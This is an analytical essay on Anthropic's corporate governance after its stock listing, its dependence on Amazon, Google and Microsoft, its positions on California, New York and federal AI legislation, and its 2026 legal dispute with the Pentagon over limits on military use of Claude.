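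The founders can also overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Before the listing, The Information described these shares as tie-breakers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). thezvi found that the votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to staff who have given up the most money, and they may be somewhat less likely to remove the Trust just to raise the share price. But they also work for the founders, and many probably trust the founders more than four outsiders.

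This is still an improvement in one respect. Under the earlier rules, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without its consent, and Anthropic had not said how large. Critics worried that big investors such as Amazon and Google might supply the votes. The two companies now hold non-voting shares, and people inside Anthropic have the power to overrule the Trust, so an investor who wants it overruled has to persuade them first.

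If Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The public shareholders then decide general matters and elect the minority of directors, while the Trust keeps its right to choose the majority. The board is also split into three groups that serve three-year terms, so a hostile investor couldn't replace all the elected directors at once. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist takeovers.

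### Whether anyone could buy Anthropic

Nobody can buy Anthropic against the wishes of a majority of its founders while their special share exists. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the holders of most of the votes, and the founders have most of the votes. A buyer could instead make a tender offer, asking shareholders directly to sell, but buying every Class A share would give it only 49.9% of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic tells investors its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult.

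A purchase could still go ahead over the objections of some founders, including Amodei. Four of the seven are enough for an ordinary decision, although some decisions need a larger majority and a sale may be one of them. The founders could also deadlock three to three if one of them abstained or left. The founders' share of the vote would then follow the public vote, and outside investors would in effect choose whether to sell.

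The founders can't sell the company by themselves either. The board has to approve a merger, and directors chosen by the Trust hold most of the seats. If four founders wanted to accept an offer from Google, they would need the support of at least one of those directors, or the employees' help to overrule the Trust. This makes a sale much harder than it was at DeepMind, whose founders gave up control in a single transaction.

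Share classes can't prevent a quasi-merger, because one company can hire another's staff without a shareholder vote. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the crisis at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. He was probably right that Anthropic's formal rules were stronger, but Microsoft had helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision without needing votes.

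Anthropic is in a better position than OpenAI was. No partner is known to have a licence that would let it continue Anthropic's work alone, and hiring most of Anthropic's about 5,300 employees would be very expensive. In 2023, Microsoft thought $25 billion would be enough to absorb OpenAI's staff, and Anthropic is now worth many times what OpenAI was then. More plausibly, if Anthropic's board paused a model for a year against the wishes of the researchers building it, a cloud company could hire a few hundred of them and give them the computers to continue.

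### Are several partners better than one?

In 2024, Amodei argued that working with both Amazon and Google gave Anthropic more freedom than relying on one of them. OpenAI's experience supports him. When Microsoft was OpenAI's only major cloud provider, Microsoft could threaten nearly all of its computing power. If Amazon cut off Anthropic today, Anthropic would lose a large part of its capacity but could keep the rest of its models and research running. Amazon would lose a customer that has promised it at least $110 billion, and would damage its own stake in Anthropic.

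Anthropic has since strengthened this argument by adding partners. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). SpaceX became a partner later. Google now accounts for about 43% of the minimum payments to the three cloud companies, Amazon for 41% and Microsoft for 17%.

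These percentages probably make the suppliers look more independent of one another than they are. Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips, so some of Anthropic's spending with Broadcom may also depend on Google's technology. Anthropic also can't move all its work freely between Amazon's chips and Google's, because it has to adapt its software to each type. And a second supplier helps much less in an emergency if it has no spare machines.

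A more serious problem is that several partners can want the same thing. Having more than one protects Anthropic if one of them makes an unreasonable demand, but not if they all make the same demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn more when Anthropic releases better models and sells more of them, so they can push it in the same direction without making threats or coordinating. Anthropic can't play one off against another to get approval for a long pause, because a pause would cost all of them money.

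Amodei is right that having several partners makes it hard for any one company to dictate a safety decision, which would be the form of dependence closest to being acquired. But for expensive decisions, such as a long delay, computing contracts matter more than shares, and adding suppliers has increased Anthropic's total bill. Anthropic could have made fewer of these commitments and grown more slowly. It would then have been freer to stop development but might have had less influence on its rivals, since Amodei thinks a leading lab is better at raising other labs' standards.

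### What the competition authorities found

Regulators have examined how these partnerships affect competition, but not how they affect safety. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic under its merger rules because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined share of the market were too small. The authority therefore didn't need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

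In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy without controlling it. This is the best official evidence for Anthropic's independence, but it is two years old, and Anthropic's commitments were far smaller then. At the end of 2025, according to Business Standard, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in computing contracts that it couldn't cancel. Its minimum payments to Google alone are now more than twice that.

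In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of how the contracts worked in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained various rights, including some to be consulted and some that limited what the labs could do with other companies. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and the partners could learn sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that these arrangements could make it harder for a lab to switch providers, but they didn't conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

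The two authorities' findings are compatible. A cloud company can lack influence over a lab's policy in the legal sense and still make it very expensive for the lab to leave. The American study is more relevant to safety, because the cost of leaving determines how much pressure a supplier can put on the lab if they ever disagree.

Anthropic has also defended its ties to Google. In late 2024, the US Justice Department wanted a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, as part of its case over Google's search monopoly. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder for the company to raise money, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Anthropic evidently thought losing Google as an investor was a bigger danger than keeping it. It now tells new shareholders that these relationships have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

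### From partners to shareholders

The listing reduced Anthropic's need for its partners' capital. Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares to the public in one week, nearly twice what Amazon and Google together had invested by October. It can now raise money from thousands of investors who don't also rent computers to it.

Anthropic's stock market listing didn't reduce its need for computing power or sales, and its partners became larger shareholders. Google led the $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are the only significant shareholders Anthropic has disclosed. The listing therefore adds pressure from the stock market to the pressure from partners.

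Public shareholders can't vote the founders out. Before they bought, Anthropic warned them that it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh that mission against profit, so an investor who sued over its delay of a dangerous model would probably have a weak case.

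A falling share price can put pressure on a company even if its shareholders have no votes. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a long decline would make it easier for rivals to recruit them. Anthropic would also get less money for any new shares it sold, and it will need a lot of money for its computing contracts. Investors already have very high expectations. In October, reports that Anthropic's growth was slowing added to a fall in technology shares, although thezvi puts its revenue growth for that quarter at 45%. Investors would be much more disappointed if Anthropic didn't release its next model.

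Founder control has not usually driven investors away. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. Successful founders can demand more control, so the share structure may not have caused the difference. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have given up much money to protect itself from shareholders.

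The protection also works against shareholders who want a company to be more careful. At Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. If some of Anthropic's shareholders proposed that the company restore its pause commitment, the founders could reject that as easily as a proposal to release models faster.

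## Anthropic's positions on AI laws and those of its investors

Anthropic and its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft all lobby on AI laws. Bills are a good test of whether a lab can contradict the companies that fund and supply it, because they all respond to the same text at about the same time, often in writing. If dependence had made Anthropic cautious, its positions should resemble its investors' on the laws those investors cared about. The positions mostly differ, although in 2024 the gap was narrower than Anthropic's reputation suggests.

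| Measure | Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft or trade groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | July 2024: would support it if amended. August 2024: benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Summer 2024: Google opposed it unless amended. August 2024: trade groups urged a veto | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | June 2025: against | June 2025: a trade group lobbied for it on behalf of members including all three | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
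| California's SB 53 | 8 September 2025: in favour | September 2025: trade groups opposed it or wanted changes | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | June 2025: no official position. December 2025: welcomed it | 2025: Google's parent, Alphabet, lobbied on it | Signed, December 2025 |
| Letter against restricting open-weight models | July 2026: declined to sign | July 2026: Microsoft and Google backed it | No bill at stake |

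Microsoft invested in Anthropic only in November 2025, so for most of these measures the relevant investors are Amazon and Google.

### SB 1047, California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety framework, which it called a "safety and security protocol", and would have let the state sue over an inadequate one before anyone was hurt.

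On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it didn't support this version, but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It mainly objected that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so a state agency could easily require the wrong ones. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted the state to make large developers publish a protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide what it contained. Under this proposal, a developer whose weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, whereas a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help.

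Two of the smaller requests would have helped Anthropic's investors. Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy a lot of computing power, and a rule on uniform pricing for computing and AI models. It said the first duplicated federal requirements and the second had nothing to do with catastrophes. Both explanations are plausible, and there is no sign that Amazon or Google asked for either change. But checks on large customers could help a government notice someone secretly training a dangerous model, so a safety-focused lab had some reason to keep them.

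Wiener amended the bill in mid-August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Reuters also reported that he had relied partly on Anthropic's input (Bensinger, 2024, *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*). Wiener's statement is the best evidence in any of these cases that Anthropic changed a bill, because he was the bill's author. But he also told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom, since California had a huge budget deficit. The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have cost money, so the deficit may explain its removal about as well as Anthropic's letter does.

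Six days after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but added, "we are not certain of this." Anthropic still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and thought the rules for outside auditors were ambiguous. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had a much weaker record on safety frameworks, said that California should pass the bill.

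Anthropic's investors were more hostile to SB 1047 than Anthropic was. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill, and that a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless lawmakers amended it. Amazon and Microsoft, like Anthropic at that point, were either lobbying against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that were. Membership of a trade group doesn't commit a company to everything the group says, but Anthropic had not clearly broken with the industry in the summer of 2024.

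Anthropic pushed more openly than Meta, Microsoft and Google to narrow the bill's protections for whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that those three companies had said little about the protections, even in long letters to lawmakers. Anthropic asked in writing to exclude contractors and to protect employees only when they reported false statements or breaches of the company's own protocol. It worried that broader protections would encourage people to leak trade secrets for reasons unrelated to safety.

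Anthropic had hoped its amendments would broaden support for the bill. The changes largely won Anthropic's own support, but a coalition including the trade group CCIA (2024) still opposed the bill on 23 August. Five days later, eight organisations urged Newsom to veto it (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state.

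This partly supports the complaint that Anthropic weakened a bill it might have supported. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some experts thought the amendments undermined the legislation. The bill lost its new regulator and much of the state's power to act before a disaster, and most of the companies that had wanted those changes still opposed it. But Wiener said he wouldn't have accepted amendments that made the bill weak. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that favoured the bill, also defended the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Both wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to sound satisfied.

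Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Anthropic's amendments addressed neither point, and in its letter Anthropic had treated the focus on large developers as an advantage. Anthropic therefore changed the bill's text, but this apparently didn't affect whether it became law. A warmer letter might have helped a little, but nothing in Newsom's reasons suggests it would have been enough.

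### What SB 53 kept

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend something better, and Wiener based a second, narrower bill partly on their report. Anthropic endorsed this bill, SB 53, on 8 September 2025, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In the same article, Amodei admitted that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

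SB 53 looks a lot like the bill Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. The table compares Anthropic's main requests from July 2024 with the final version of each bill.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety policies contain | Mostly | Yes |
| No new agency for frontier models | Agency removed, but some powers moved elsewhere | Yes |
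| Before any harm, act only on missing or broken policies, false statements and imminent danger | Partly | Mostly |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes, except in emergencies |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | No | Yes |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | No | Yes |
| Liability if a weak policy contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No |

Anthropic deserves only limited credit for supporting SB 53, because it announced its support three days after the date of an amended text that weakened the bill. The last round of cuts removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes these cuts to "opposition concerns", and Anthropic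 wasn't among the opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, though some of them may not have had time to respond to the latest version.

The veto probably explains the content of SB 53 better than Anthropic's letter does. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and Newsom's experts had recommended transparency. Many of Anthropic's 2024 requests were also ones any developer would want. Anthropic's clearest contribution was political, because a frontier company's support made it harder for opponents to claim that no such company could operate under the law. Wiener praised Amodei's leadership afterwards, but senators tend to praise their supporters, and he doesn't seem to have said that the endorsement decided the outcome.

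The important row missing from the table is shared liability, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal in July 2024. A month later it warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It listed stronger incentives among three elements it considered essential. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, but a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's main duties. By the standard it set in 2024, Anthropic endorsed a law that lacked something essential, though it may have been the best law available after the veto.

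Anthropic (2025) supported SB 53 by arguing that, without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete." That risk is the weak point of the race to the top. A law can also cover developers that have done little voluntarily. Anthropic had told Newsom in 2024 that some developers had no safety policy, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public about their tests.

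Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Five months after endorsing SB 53, Anthropic weakened its own policy by removing the pause commitment, and the law gave the state no power to stop such a change.

### The ban on state AI laws

Anthropic contradicted its investors most directly over a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The trade association INCOMPAS lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, argued that conflicting state rules would hurt America in its race against China. None of the four companies would comment,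 according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, so they avoided having to defend the lobbying done on their behalf.

Amodei opposed the ban under his own name in the New York Times. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" and thought AI might fundamentally change the world within two years. He argued that a ban without a federal plan would leave states unable to act and the country without a national policy. Anthropic says it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

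The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Amodei's essay. Having a leading AI company on record against a measure that others presented as essential to the industry must have been useful. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A margin that large means many senators had reasons of their own, and state governments of both parties had objected to losing their powers. The ban would very probably have failed even without Amodei.

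But his ability to publish the essay matters more to the question of independence than the outcome does. Amazon and Google were already major investors in Anthropic, and their trade group wanted the ban. Neither company is known to have retaliated, and both later invested more.

### New York and the money in politics

Anthropic was less bold about New York's RAISE Act. When the state legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, wrote that the company had no official position. He worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law in December, but only after Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it.

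Google's parent, Alphabet, was more active. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in early December that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, presumably to soften or stop them. The final RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk in the same terms as California's SB 53, so SB 53 probably served as a model. If Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53 pass, it may also have had some indirect influence in New York, but that inference rests on several uncertain assumptions.

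Both sides have also begun funding election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI and had run a website against SB 1047. The network's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

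These figures are early and incomplete, and nobody can yet trace a law to either side's money. By donating, Anthropic has stopped relying on example and argument alone. The donation may also make its arguments less persuasive, because a company's warnings to legislators about a danger sound less disinterested once it has helped pay for their elections.

### The quarrel over open models

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, a category in which Chinese developers were ahead. OpenAI, Google and dozens of others signed over a weekend, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

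Amodei's reply was milder than the refusal. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and that less capable ones were "a public good". He also thought that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. But he wanted tighter controls on the inputs to dangerous models, especially the advanced chips that reach authoritarian governments. Anthropic also accuses Chinese labs of industrial-scale distillation, which means training cheap models on Claude's answers. Critics reply that distillation is a normal technique, and that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books has little standing to complain.

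Anthropic has a serious safety argument for refusing to sign. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason, because free models compete with Claude on price. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and have the same commercial interest, yet they signed. That makes a purely commercial explanation of Anthropic's refusal less convincing but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI and Google may have judged that signing would do them little harm and improve their reputation.

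The episode failed as an attempt to lead the industry. Anthropic's two biggest rivals moved away from its position within days, and neither is known to have reconsidered after Amodei's post. Independence let Anthropic disagree with nearly everyone, including two of its investors, but it didn't make anyone follow. Legislators may also discount the views of a lab that is alone on one issue after another, particularly while it is fighting with the federal government, as Anthropic was that year.

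### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of exaggerating dangers to win public support for rules that it was best placed to follow (Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). Reason, a libertarian magazine, made a similar argument about Amodei's essay on the federal ban, warning that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Sacks isn't neutral either, as a prominent technology investor who served an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but his charge should still be judged on its merits.

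Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so the law required it to change very little.

But the charge doesn't fit the details of the bills well. Rules that protect an established company usually burden newcomers, and SB 53 mostly spares them. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a short report with basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The main duties fall on Anthropic's largest rivals, which can easily afford them. In 2024 Anthropic also asked for SB 1047 to include a way to raise its threshold over time, so that it would cover fewer models, and to exempt most developers who adapt someone else's model. Amodei told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition."

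The two complaints about Anthropic also conflict. If it had wanted heavy rules to keep competitors out, it wouldn't have spent the summer of 2024 trying to make SB 1047 lighter. SB 53 is light for everyone, which counts against the more cynical view that Anthropic wants rules that burden others but not itself.

The stance has not helped Anthropic in Washington either. Its endorsement of SB 53 displeased the White House, and that September Amodei was absent from a dinner there for the heads of the leading technology companies. Anthropic may have gained more from customers who like its caution than it lost in political favour, but that gain would come from its reputation, not from writing rules that shut out competitors.

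Sacks's argument is stronger against Anthropic's later proposal. Axios reports that the company has proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release. Such screening would be harder on a small developer than on Anthropic, and hardest on one that gives its model away and has no revenue to pay for the process.

Anthropic had signaled this change of position in August 2024, when it told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew what worked. It gave aerospace as an example of an industry where such rules do make sense, and two years later it asked for an aviation-style regulator. The earlier statement suggests that Anthropic didn't invent the proposal to suit its business in 2026, although by then it could also afford to comply with almost any rules.

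### Employees who disagree with a parent company

A lab inside a larger company would have found it difficult to take most of these positions. Google dealt with California's legislators on SB 1047 in its own name, and Google DeepMind took no widely known public position of its own. DeepMind's staff could still speak for themselves. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, records that at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in September 2024 urging Newsom to sign the bill, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had criticised.

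In July 2026, days after the letter on open models, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Google DeepMind, petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic joined the petition as a company, while the Google DeepMind employees signed only as individuals.

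## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost some goodwill in Washington by opposing bills and declining to sign letters. In February 2026 it refused a direct demand from the Pentagon, and the government responded by trying to remove Claude from the military's supply chain. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's main partners, also supply the Pentagon, so the dispute showed what they would do when supporting Anthropic could hurt their own business. The Pentagon made the same demand of other AI companies, so their responses show whether any of them followed Anthropic's example.

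### The refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, which it did through Amazon's cloud. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision.

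Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was partly technical. It said in a court filing that it "currently does not have confidence" that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare, according to Anews' *Microsoft backs Anthropic in legal challenge against Pentagon* (2026). Anthropic could presumably drop that objection if its models became reliable enough. Better models would only make mass surveillance more effective, so the limit on surveillance looks more permanent.

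Defence officials called the limits unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. If that was true, either side could have given way without losing much immediately. But someone has to decide whether a particular use counts as mass surveillance, and the law can change. Anthropic wanted its contract to settle these questions, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to do anything lawful. The Next Web reports that emails released in court also show the dispute was over guardrails rather than access.

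Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

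The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also claimed that government contractors would have to stop using Claude in every part of their business. The formal decision, on 3 March, was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

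On 6 March the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The 180 days ran out in early September, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September officials were still planning to move the last classified work to other models by October.

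### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon made designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces in a federal district court in San Francisco, and the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The wording of the two laws differs slightly, and much of the litigation depended on that difference.

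| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Early ruling, spring 2026 | Court blocks the government's wider ban for the time being | Court refuses to suspend the designation |
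| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the appeals court's reasoning. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product's design. It accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it in the statute.

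The majority's reading covers much ordinary software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying or that sends out updates could be a supply-chain risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

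The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. The appeals court saw a contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal through years of Anthropic's public warnings about AI. Both courts could be partly right. Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon dropped the company, but the Pentagon could have ended the contract without telling other contractors to stop using Claude in their military work.

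On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

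### What Anthropic's partners did

| Company | In public | In private, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Belongs to a trade group that expressed concern; kept selling Claude for non-defence work | Its chief executive discussed the dispute with Amodei but declined to take Anthropic's side with Hegseth |
| Google | Kept selling Claude for non-defence work | No known action |
| Microsoft | Backed Anthropic in court; kept selling Claude for non-defence work | No known action |
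| Nvidia | Belongs to the same trade group as Amazon | No known action |

Amazon was in the most awkward position, because Anthropic is the largest user of its AI chips and the Pentagon is a customer of its cloud. According to two people cited in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, would not defend Anthropic when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth shortly before the formal designation. Amazon also helped its defence customers switch from Claude to other models on its cloud, which met the Pentagon's demand and let Amazon keep the business.

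Amazon's silence doesn't prove that it opposed the refusal, though. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another thought that speaking up might make matters worse. The trade group was just as cautious. In its letter, described in The Japan News' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), it expressed concern about the use of a supply-chain designation in a contract dispute but did not name Anthropic.

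Some financial investors pressed for a settlement. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the administration, according to CNA's *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on military contractors using Claude. Several were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." But none is reported to have told him to drop the limits. Some thought he couldn't, because he would lose employees and customers who had come to Anthropic for its principles.

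Microsoft went furthest in supporting Anthropic. On 10 March it asked the San Francisco court to block the designation and said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to let machines start a war independently. The second point is weaker than Anthropic's limit, since an autonomous weapon can kill people without starting a war. Microsoft also had its own products to protect. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that the company told the court Claude was a "foundational layer" of what it sold to the military. An immediate ban would have forced Microsoft to rebuild those products.

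Anews also wrote, citing The Guardian, that Google, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI had signed Microsoft's brief, but this is probably wrong. The Decoder's detailed account of the filings lists Microsoft and a group of Google and OpenAI employees, who signed as individuals. If Google or Amazon had opposed the Pentagon in court over Anthropic, other reports would surely have given it more attention.

Some of Anthropic's other supporters had opposed it on legislation. Chamber of Progress, the trade group that fought both of California's safety bills, joined civil liberties organisations in arguing that Anthropic's rules for Claude are protected speech. These groups wanted to limit the government's power over companies, and they could support Anthropic in court without agreeing with it about AI.

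The partners' conduct counts against the strong claim that a lab can't speak out if it depends on other companies. Anthropic refused even though its main cloud partners did business with the military. None of them stopped selling Claude to ordinary customers or is known to have threatened Anthropic's access to computing power. But only Microsoft gave Anthropic much help, and it was also protecting its own products.

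### The export restrictions of June

Amazon had a much larger effect three months later, apparently by accident. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Jassy mentioned the flaw on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was concerned about other companies' frontier models too.

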